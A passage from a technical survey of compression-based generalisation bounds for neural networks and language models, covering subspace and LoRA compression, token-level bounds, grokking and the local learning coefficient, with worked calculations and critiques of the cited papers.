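They also account for choosing the best result from a search over settings. Their full grid has 720 combinations, made up of 4 learning rates, 18 values of $d$, 5 choices for the number of allowed values and 2 ways to initialise them. Recording which combination was chosen takes 10 bits. By calculation, this raises the MNIST bound by less than 0.02 percentage points.

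The winning MNIST network has $d=1{,}000$ and $L=7$. For those settings the formula gives at most 2,992 bits, or 0.37 KiB, close to the reported 0.38.

### Bounds for image networks

To see how much the subspace contributes, Lotfi and colleagues also pruned the network in rounds, as Han and colleagues had, then quantised and coded it as before. They compared the two methods on datasets including FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). All the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

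| Dataset | Pruning: size | Pruning: error bound | Subspace: size | Subspace: error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.5 KiB | 47.9% | 0.4 KiB | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 3.5 KiB | 54.9% | 0.8 KiB | 32.8% |
| SVHN | 4.3 KiB | 74.4% | 1.3 KiB | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.8 KiB | 100% | 1.2 KiB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.7 KiB | 99.9% | 4.1 KiB | 94.6% |

The gap is widest on CIFAR-10, where pruning could remove only 52% of the weights before accuracy fell sharply, whereas it removed 98.8% on MNIST. For ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues compressed the MobileViT network to 46.3 KiB and lowered the bound from 96.5% to 93.5% according to their tables, though their text gives 94.1%.

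The networks with these short descriptions are much less accurate. Solving Catoni's formula for the training error, given the sizes and bounds, shows that the MNIST network gets about 4% of its training images wrong, the CIFAR-10 network about a third, and the ImageNet network nearly three quarters. Zhou and colleagues' MobileNet got only 35% of the ImageNet training images wrong. The newer ImageNet bound is lower because the description is much shorter, even though the classifier is much worse.

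If $\theta_0$ comes from a network already trained on ImageNet, the description has to cover only the change from that network. The CIFAR-10 bound then falls from 58.2% to 35.1%, with a description of about 1 KiB. The guarantee remains valid because the ImageNet network does not depend on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does not cover what the network learned from ImageNet.

### Priors fitted to part of the data

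The same idea works within a single dataset. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on part of the data, treated it as $\theta_0$ and computed the bound from the rest, as Bazinet and colleagues later did for their compressed surrogates. The bounds improve dramatically:

| Dataset | Share of data used for the prior | Error bound | Error bound with a prior fixed before any data |
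|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 80% | 10.1% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 44.4% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 40.9% | 93.5% |

In every row, the best value of $d$ was zero. The network learned nothing from the second part of the data, and there was nothing to compress. With $m$ examples held back, the guarantee reduces to roughly

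$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Dm/\delta)+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $\hat L(h)$ is the error on the held-back examples and the $D$ inside the logarithm pays for the search over $d$. This is an ordinary test on a validation set with a slightly larger margin. For a network with a million weights and 10,000 held-back CIFAR-10 images, the margin is 3.7 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same network without any search, gives 1.2.

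Lotfi and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 by training networks on part of the data and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the rest. The resulting bounds matched or beat those from earlier, more elaborate methods with data-dependent priors. They conclude that such bounds explain little. If all the learning happens while fitting the prior, the bound shows that the finished network does well on held-back images, but not why training produces such a network.

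When the prior is fixed before any data is seen, the network's compressed size accounts for everything it learned, and the network can be used to compress the training labels. Storing the CIFAR-10 labels directly takes 20.3 KiB. Lotfi and colleagues could store a network plus the corrections to its predictions in 8.6 KiB, which meets the condition that Hinton and van Camp set in 1993. A data-dependent prior doesn't compress the labels in this way, because the receiver would need most of them to build the prior. A validation set is the better choice for someone who only wants a low, reliable bound on error.

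### Language models, one document at a time

Text raises two problems that images do not. The proof requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text (words or pieces of words) depend on one another. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the loss to have an upper limit, and the usual loss of a language model, $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct token, has none.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by counting each document as one sample. Its loss is the average number of bits per token. For the second, they mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

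$$p'(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p(x)+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss cannot exceed 18.9 bits, even if the model gives the correct token zero probability. The mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The penalty in the bound is proportional to the width of the loss's possible range, which is 18.8 bits here. Lotfi and colleagues can tune $\alpha$ after training, as long as the description includes its value.

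They trained on OpenWebText, a collection of about eight million web documents. Evaluating a model on all of it would take three days on eight graphics processors, so they evaluated 10,000 random documents instead, which took 45 minutes on one processor. The extra uncertainty from sampling is calculated to add about 0.2 bits to the bound.

Their compression method, SubLoRA, combines random subspaces with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, but two factors of rank 4 have only 6,144 between them. People normally use LoRA to fine-tune a finished model. Here it starts from random weights, and the entries of the thin matrices themselves come from a shorter list $w$ through a fixed random matrix:

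$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

The results for GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, show that the two reductions help each other:

| Training method | Bound, bits per token | Loss on held-out text, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then quantisation and coding | 70.76 | 4.35 |
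| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

SubLoRA also gave upper bounds of 96.4% on the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is wrong and 58.3% on the share for which the right token is not among its top hundred choices. For versions of GPT-2 with up to 849 million weights, the bounds were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

These were the first meaningful bounds for language models trained from scratch, but the compressed models perform poorly. A loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,480, compared with 20 for the ordinary model. Lotfi and colleagues also report that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

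### Counting tokens instead of documents

With only eight million samples, a description has to be very short to give a tight guarantee. Stored at 4 bits per weight, GPT-2 small takes about 500 million bits, which makes the square root in the bound 4.6 and the penalty nearly 90 bits per token. If each of OpenWebText's roughly nine billion tokens counted as a sample, the penalty for the same description would be 2.6 bits per token.

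Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained such a bound from Azuma's inequality. This result applies to a series of fair bets in which each stake may depend on earlier outcomes. Given the text so far, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value is a fair bet in this sense, so the average difference stays small even though the tokens are not independent. With $m$ tokens and a prior $\pi$,

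$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[\ell(X_i)\mid x_{<i}\big]\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(x_i)+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the smoothed loss in bits, $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $\hat\Delta$ is the typical width of the range of the loss. A small addition to the model sets a separate $\alpha$ for each token, which lowers the bound further.

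| Model | Compression | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | SubLoRA | 10.49 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small | Structured ("Monarch") matrices | 7.65 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small | Ordinary training, then quantisation | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | Ordinary training, then quantisation | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2-bit quantisation | 4.28 | 14.97 |
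| LLaMA2-13B | 2-bit quantisation | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 2-bit quantisation | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The LLaMA2 figures use the Amber dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens and the size of each model's quantised file after gzip compression. Random subspaces no longer help. In one comparison, adding a subspace to another kind of structured matrix raised the bound from 8.03 to 10.02 bits, because with so many samples the saving in size no longer made up for the loss of accuracy. The best bounds now cover models that write fluent text and that people use in practice.

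The larger number of samples comes with a weaker guarantee. On the left of the inequality, the contexts $x_{<i}$ come from the training text, and only the next token is drawn afresh. If the training data contain the words "The committee decided to", the bound covers how well the model predicts the words that could come next, but not how it handles an opening it has never seen. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can usually follow a given context, so a model can't do well by memorising the one that did. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though this is modest evidence because it comes from a few models of one family. The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and ask which changes to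 make. An antibody model with 94 million weights reached a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with tables that record how often each token follows the previous $k$ tokens, to check whether a bound of 7.6 bits could reflect only word frequencies.

| Previous tokens visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, quantised | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
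| Frequency table | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

The tables do better than GPT-2 when the context is at most one previous token. With more context, the tables need too many entries, while the bound for GPT-2 keeps improving, so the frequencies of single tokens and pairs cannot explain that improvement. However, most of it comes from the first four tokens of context, and the other thousand or so improve the bound by only 0.3 bits.

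### Compute-optimal models at 4 bits

LLaMA2-70B has a weaker guarantee than LLaMA2-7B because its description is ten times as long and the amount of text is the same. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. A widely used rule from the 2022 Chinchilla study is to train on about 20 tokens per weight to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, computed bounds for models that follow this rule.

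The samples are again tokens in their training contexts, and the loss is the log loss, now in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If a model has $N$ weights of $b$ bits each and trains on $D$ tokens, its description length per token is

$$C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2,$$

which does not grow with the model as long as $N/D$ stays at 1/20. The bound for the quantised and smoothed model is

$$R\le\hat R+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R).$$

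Here $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model, $\hat R_q$ is that of the quantised model, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around its expected value under the model's predictions. Smoothing adds the term $\sqrt{2C}$. The main advance is that the large factor $\ln V$ now multiplies $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$. To achieve this, Finzi and colleagues had to prove a new inequality that accounts for the measured variation of the loss.

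They work through an estimate for 3-bit weights and a vocabulary of 50,000, so $C$ is about 1/9 and $\ln V$ is about 11. The four terms after $\hat R$ are 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10 nats, which total 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guarantee is near 4, compared with 11 for guessing uniformly. Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of about 2.6 nats before adding any term for smoothing.

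The evaluation used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Finzi and colleagues took each model at the point in training where it had seen about 20 tokens per weight and quantised it to 4 bits with GPTQ. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. For the others, the bound fell as the models grew, along with the training loss. The penalty shrank only a little, since its two largest terms depend only on $C$, which was fixed at 4 bits per weight. Only the variation of the loss and the damage from quantisation decreased, and together they make up a fraction of a nat. *Requential Coding* (2026) improves on these bounds with a code that does not store the weights one by one.

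### Counting active features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features instead of bits per weight. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations in one layer of a language model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers use these entries, called features, to interpret what a model represents. Both networks stay frozen. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run sample text through them, list the $P$ features out of $m$ that ever become active, and allow the model to use only those. The possible choices number $\binom mP$, and the logarithm of this number takes the place of the description length:

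$$\ln\binom mP\le P\ln\frac{em}{P}.$$

Each sample is a sequence of 32 tokens, and the loss is the smoothed number of bits per token. With 70,000 sequences, the bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits per token, just under the 15.62 expected from random guessing. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion weights, the bound is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

The feature count explains less than these figures suggest. In GPT-2, 24,399 of the 24,576 features were active, so the "sparse" set is nearly the whole dictionary. The formula on the right is also very loose in this range. Choosing 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing 177 to drop. The exact logarithm of the number of choices is about 1,050, but the formula gives 24,575. By calculation, using the exact count would cut the complexity penalty from 7.0 bits to 1.4 and the bound to about 9.3. If every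 feature were active, there would be only one possible choice and the penalty would disappear, leaving only a test of a frozen model on fresh text.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter bound. Their measurements imply that this bound would be below 7.7 bits for GPT-2. They defend the feature count as a structural explanation, but it has the same weakness as the data-dependent priors, because the bound covers only what happens after all the learning is done.

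### Describing only the fine-tuning

Two other papers from 2026 also start from a finished model, but they include some learning in the bound. Both use TinyLoRA, which brings back the random subspace. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$, takes the main directions of that matrix ($U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, from its singular value decomposition), and trains only a few numbers $v_i$ that multiply fixed random matrices $P_i$:

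$$W=W_0+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that judge whether another model's answer to a prompt is safe. They bound the share of wrong verdicts and the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the correct label. In one configuration for a judge with eight billion weights, the adjustment consists of 32 numbers of 2 bits each. They share one 16-bit scale across all the layers, because a separate scale for each layer would add 512 bits. The total is therefore 80 bits. In the square-root form of the bound, these 80 bits add 1 percentage point with their largest dataset, which has 300,567 samples (each a prompt and an answer), and 19 points with their smallest, which has 792.

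On the largest dataset, the bounds on the error rate were between 16.9% and 22.6% for the five judges tested. Ordinary LoRA took 0.8 million to 28 million bits on that dataset and gave a bound of 100%. The tiny adjustments had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA's.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a lower bound on the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each prompt counts as one sample. The basic proof does not allow the model's answers to be random, as they are when its tokens are sampled. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw noise separately from a fixed distribution, add it to the score of each possible token and pick the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the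 prompt and noise together now determine the answer.

Training the few TinyLoRA numbers directly by reinforcement learning gave weak models. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large LoRA adjustment to Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model, and then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it on text the TinyLoRA version had written. The bound's penalty depends only on the final adjustment, not on how it was trained. Skipping the imitation step lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average. For mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning.

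All these figures assume that the frozen model was not trained on the examples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues state this condition and know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the judges' training data. Zhu and colleagues' bounds also depend on it, and several of their prompts come from public collections of problems. If the frozen model was trained on such problems, its weights could already contain part of the answer, which the description length would not include.

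## Using compressibility to compare the complexity of trained networks

Compressed size can be useful for comparing networks even when it is too large to guarantee anything about test error. If one network can be compressed to half the size of another before its predictions get worse, it probably holds less information about its training data. Researchers have used such comparisons to distinguish networks that memorise their training examples from networks that generalise, and to track how compressible a single network is during training.

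### The measuring procedure

1. Choose a compressor with an adjustable strength, such as the share of weights to prune or the number of values to round to.
2. Choose how far the loss may rise.
3. Compress each trained network more and more strongly, starting from the original weights each time, until the loss has risen by that amount.
4. Record the strongest acceptable setting, or the file size it gives.

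Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, set the smallest weights to zero until the training loss is 10% above its original value. They define the network's prunability as the share of weights that remains, so a low value means a simple network. They do not retrain, because they want to measure the network that training produced. Deep compression retrains, which gives smaller files, but their size then partly reflects the extra training.

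In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) record a file size. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) record how coarsely they can round a language model's weights.

| Study | Compressor | Tolerated rise in loss | Recorded quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Magnitude pruning in one cut | 10% of the original loss | Share of weights kept |
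| DeMoss and colleagues | Low-rank approximation, rounding, then the program bzip2 | 1 in the main results | File size |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Rounding to an evenly spaced grid | 0.5 in the main results | Number of grid intervals |

These tolerances differ greatly. For an image network with a training loss of 0.01, a 10% tolerance allows a rise of only 0.001. A rise from 0 to 1 nat lowers the probability that a network typically assigns to the correct answer from 100% to 37%. For a language model, a rise of 0.5 nats multiplies the perplexity by 1.65, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 16.5. The size measured at that point is the size of a noticeably worse model than the original.

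Urdshals and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.5 because their models' loss starts to climb steeply around that value. DeMoss and colleagues point out that one can also choose the tolerance using the minimum description length principle, by taking the value that minimises the network's compressed size plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on its training data.

### Random labels

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so any sensible measure of complexity should be higher for that network than for one that fits real labels. Zhou and colleagues tested whether compressibility meets this standard, using ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced a varying share of the labels with random ones, and every network still reached 100% training accuracy. They then pruned the networks to a series of sparsities and measured training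 accuracy at each.

At 50% sparsity, all the networks still fitted their training labels almost perfectly, even when every label was random. ResNet-56 has about 850,000 weights, and 40,000 random labels amount to 133,000 bits, so half the weights could store them all at about a third of a bit each. This makes the result less surprising than Zhou and colleagues suggest. Beyond 50%, the networks with more random labels lost accuracy faster. The experiment used one architecture and one pruning method, and it measured sparsity rather than the full number of bits.

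Zhou and colleagues also prove that overfitting sets a limit on compression, whatever the compressor. Their theorem treats the trained network $\hat h$ as a random object, because it depends on a random training set of $n$ examples. Let $a$ be its average training error and $b$ its average test error. In bits, the entropy of the network is at least

$$H(\hat h)\ge n\big[1-l\,h_2(p)-(1-l)\,h_2(q)\big],$$

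$$l=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad p=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad q=\frac{1-a}{2-a-b},$$

where $h_2(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$.

The proof starts by drawing $n$ pairs of examples and tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. If the trained network has overfitted, someone who knows the pairs but not the results of the tosses can use it to guess those results, because it makes fewer mistakes on examples it has trained on. The tosses contain $n$ bits of information, and the network must contain at least as much information as it reveals about them.

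With random labels in ten categories, a perfect fit has $a=0$ and $b=0.9$, and the formula gives 0.76 bits per training example. For a network that fits real labels perfectly and has a test error of 6%, it gives only 0.03 bits per example. For 40,000 images, the totals are about 30,300 and 1,200 bits. No code fixed in advance can use fewer bits than this on average over possible training sets, though it may use fewer on an individual network. This lower limit is loose, since storing the random labels takes 133,000 bits, but it rises with the amount of overfitting.

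For random labels, the earlier counting argument covers individual networks, and Lotfi and colleagues give a version that allows for an imperfect fit. If there are $C$ categories, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random labels, every network $h$ satisfies

$$K(h)\ge n\log_2 C-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{h(y_i\mid x_i)}-\log_2\frac1\delta-2.$$

Here $K(h)$ is the network's Kolmogorov complexity, and $h(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability it gives to the label of image $i$. Their compressed network for the real CIFAR-10 labels took up 1.2 KiB. By this formula, a network of that size needs at least 3.1 bits per label to correct its predictions on 50,000 random labels. Guessing needs 3.3 bits per label, so a network of that size could learn almost nothing about the random labels.

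### Shuffled pixels and the choice of architecture

Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. They trained both in random subspaces of various dimensions, rounded the trained numbers to seven values and calculated the error bound. This differs slightly from the standard procedure because the bound combines compressed size with training error instead of fixing a tolerance.

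On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network had a shorter description and a better bound than the fully connected network. Shuffling the pixels made the convolutional network much less compressible, and its bound became worse than that of the fully connected network. Reusing the same small grid of weights across an image helps only if neighbouring pixels are related. Shuffling all images in the same way only renumbers the fully connected network's inputs, so its bound hardly changed. With shuffled labels, both networks had a bound of 100% at every subspace dimension.

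Lotfi and colleagues found a similar result with rotated digits. They compared two networks with about 1.45 million weights each, one of which was built to treat rotated copies of an image alike. On 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, this network compressed further and had a better bound than the ordinary one. The advantage disappeared on upright MNIST digits. How well a network compresses therefore depends on both the data and how well the network's architecture suits them.

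The training method made less difference. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each small random batch of examples, and many researchers suspect that this randomness steers networks towards simple solutions. Lotfi and colleagues compared it with training on all examples at once. On MNIST, the best bounds were 11.6% with random batches and 11.2% with all examples at once. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they were 74.7% and 75.3%. A smaller convolutional network had a better bound with random batches, at 58.2% against 61.4%. Repeated runs differed by about half a point, so that gap is probably real, but networks can be compressible without the randomness.

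### Compressed size during grokking

Some networks first memorise their training examples and learn to generalise only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues named this grokking in 2022, after seeing it in small networks that learned arithmetic. It is a useful test case because training accuracy is 100% both before and after the network learns to generalise, so only the way it reaches its answers differs.

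DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each task has 12,769 possible equations, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them. To measure a network at a given moment, an automatic search tries many combinations of two settings:

1. A threshold $\tau$ determines how many of the main directions (singular values) of each weight matrix to keep.
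2. A step size $\Delta$ determines how coarsely to round the remaining numbers.
3. If the loss has changed by less than the tolerance, bzip2 compresses the result, and the search keeps the smallest file.

Approximating an $r\times s$ matrix with $k$ directions requires storing $k(r+s)$ numbers instead of $rs$. For the 512 × 128 matrices in these transformers, the approximation saves space only if $k$ is at most 102.

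The compressed size rose while the networks memorised, then fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage complex solutions) also grew more complex while memorising, but they stayed complex and never generalised. The pattern was the same at every tolerance tested. A looser tolerance gave smaller files, and at the end of training the size fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the tolerance.

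Part of this result depends on how the networks were regularised. DeMoss and colleagues combined weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, with noise in the weights and a penalty on

$$H_{\text{svd}}=-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i,$$

where $\bar\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a weight matrix, scaled to add up to 1. The quantity $e^{H_{\text{svd}}}$ acts as an effective number of directions. For singular values in the ratio 2:1:1 it is 2.83. The penalty favours matrices with few main directions, and the compressor stores exactly such matrices cheaply, so these networks were bound to look simpler at the end than those trained with weight decay alone.

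The files were also too large to guarantee anything about test error. The training labels for addition come to only 2.2 KB by calculation. The file sizes show when a network became simpler, but it may still have had room to store every training label.

A measure that does not compress weights gives similar results. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) count how many different linear functions a network uses. They move in a straight line between two inputs and check whether the output also changes along a straight line. If it does, one linear function can serve both inputs. They repeat this for many pairs to build a table of similarities, then calculate an entropy from the table to get the effective number of groups of inputs that share a linear function.

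The number of linear functions fell steadily between memorising and generalising on three tasks. On one task, in which the network compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, the number unexpectedly rose again after the network had generalised. The turning points were at 15 and 20 linear functions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating each digit as three cases and as four, since the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 have the same answer. For modular addition they examined all the layers, and only the first hidden layer showed the gradual fall.

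### The local learning coefficient

Rounding moves every weight slightly, so a network can tolerate coarse rounding if many nearby settings of the weights predict almost equally well. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, turns this into a measure of complexity. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume behaves like

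$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. Here are three losses for a network with two weights, each between −1 and 1, whose trained values are both zero:

| Rise in loss | Volume $V(\epsilon)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
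| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | $4\sqrt\epsilon$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt\epsilon\,\big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\big)$ | 1/2 | 2 |

For a bowl-shaped loss, as in the first row, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, however steep the bowl. In the second row, $w_2$ has no effect on the loss. In the third, either weight can change freely without affecting the loss while the other is zero. Large networks have many such redundancies, so their $\lambda$ can be far below half the number of weights.

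Urdshals and colleagues connect $\lambda$ to description length. They prove that some two-part code, which describes a predictor and then the data with its help, can transmit $n$ data points with only

$$\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1)$$

nats more than an ideal code that already knows the source of the data. The code gives shorter descriptions to predictors that occupy a larger volume of weights. With $n$ data points, it is enough to specify the predictor to within about $1/n$ in loss, which costs $-\ln V(1/n)$, or about $\lambda\ln n$. The proof assumes independent data and a model that can represent their source exactly, which is at best an approximation for language models.

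### Bits per weight

Their argument for quantisation is less formal. A grid with spacing $h$ divides the space of $d$ weights into cells with a volume of about $h^d$. If every point in the cell around the trained weights is to keep the loss within the tolerance, the cell's volume cannot exceed $V(\epsilon)$, so

$$h^d\le\epsilon^\lambda\Big(\ln\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

up to a constant factor. With $n_q$ intervals per weight, $h$ is proportional to $1/n_q$ and each weight takes $\log_2 n_q$ bits. Taking logarithms at the point where the two sides are equal gives the critical number of bits:

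$$b=\log_2 n_q=\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon+O\!\left(\frac{\log\log(1/\epsilon)}{d}\right).$$

For a fixed tolerance, the bits per weight should therefore grow in proportion to $\lambda$.

The formula can give too few bits because a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region where the loss is within tolerance. Suppose two weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is $w_1^2$ and the tolerance is 1/256. The formula gives $\tfrac14\times 8=2$ bits per weight. But rounding must change $w_1$ by no more than 1/16, which takes intervals of width 1/8, or 16 of them between −1 and 1. An even grid therefore uses 4 bits for $w_1$ and another 4 for $w_2$, even though $w_2$ doesn't affect the loss. The formula is right only for a code that can use 4 bits for one weight and none for the other.

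### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the predicted relationship on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded all weights to an evenly spaced grid that includes zero, clipped the largest at the limit that gave the lowest loss, and found the number of grid intervals at which the loss had risen by 0.5.

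They could not calculate $\lambda$ exactly, so they estimated it by letting the weights wander randomly around their trained values $w^*$, with a preference for low loss:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in the loss $L_n$, where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the walk is biased towards low loss. For a bowl-shaped loss with $d$ weights, the average rise is $d/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is $d/2$, which is the correct value. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

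The critical number of intervals rose with the estimated $\lambda$. The relationship was nearly linear over a large range of training steps, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The fits exclude some training steps where the points did not follow the line.

This close fit supports the formula less than it seems to. The formula predicts a straight line for $\log_2 n_q$, but the plots show $n_q$ itself. Straight lines in $n_q$ and $\log_2 n_q$ are hard to tell apart over a short range but differ over a long one. Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the critical number of intervals against the training step gives similar curves, so a measure that only tracked training time might fit nearly as well.

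The estimates are also far too small for the formula to give the right number of bits. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. With a tolerance of 0.5, the formula would give the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta=30$, so by the definition of the estimate, a value of 100 means the loss rose by an average of 3.3 during the random walk. That is well above the tolerance of 0.5, and far above the very small $\epsilon$ for which the theory holds.

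Other ways of damaging the models gave less regular results:

- **Rounding without choosing the clipping limit.** The critical number of intervals still rose with $\hat\lambda$, but straight lines fitted less well.
- **Factorisation.** Replacing weight matrices with products of thinner ones mostly gave the expected result, as models with a higher $\hat\lambda$ had to keep more of their parameters. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the share levelled off late in training. Its loss started to climb steeply only after a rise of 1 to 1.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 may be too strict there.
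- **Random noise.** With noise in proportion to each weight's size, models with a higher $\hat\lambda$ mostly tolerated less of it. With equal noise on all weights the pattern was less clear, probably because the typical size of the weights changes during training.
- **Pruning attention heads.** They removed randomly chosen heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) and retrained for 1,000 steps. The loss rose and fell so erratically that they did not compare the results with $\hat\lambda$.

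Changing the tolerance altered the numbers for rounding, factorisation and noise but not the general shape of the curves.

### Noise left over from initialisation

Much of the randomness in the initial weights remains in the trained network without affecting its predictions, but an ordinary file compressor still has to store all of it. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the unaltered weights, the file size hardly changed during training and did not show the rise and fall in complexity that accompanies grokking. Their full procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller. Rounding alone produced files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and their sizes did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in the networks trained with weight decay.

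In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measure the patterns in the weights without checking the loss. They round each weight to 8 bits and split the result into eight grids of zeros and ones, one for each bit. They cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks and look up the complexity of each distinct block in a table, built by simulating huge numbers of tiny computer programs and counting how often each block appears as output. They then divide the total complexity by that of random weights.

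Training on more pictures of clothing improved test accuracy and lowered this ratio, while the gzip-compressed size of the weights did not track learning. The ratio rose when a network overfitted. In a grokking experiment, it stayed high until the network generalised, then fell. The changes are probably small. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that the largest network's complexity fell to about 5% of its initial value, but their table gives a ratio of 95.5% for a trained network with 86% accuracy, so they may mean a fall *by* about 5%.

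For large networks, this total is not a description length, because nobody could rebuild the weights from the information it counts. A billion weights provide 62.5 million blocks in each layer of bits, but there are only 65,536 possible blocks, so each one appears about 950 times on average. The formula counts each distinct block once and adds the logarithm of its number of copies, which is about 10 bits for 950 copies, but it does not include the positions of those copies.

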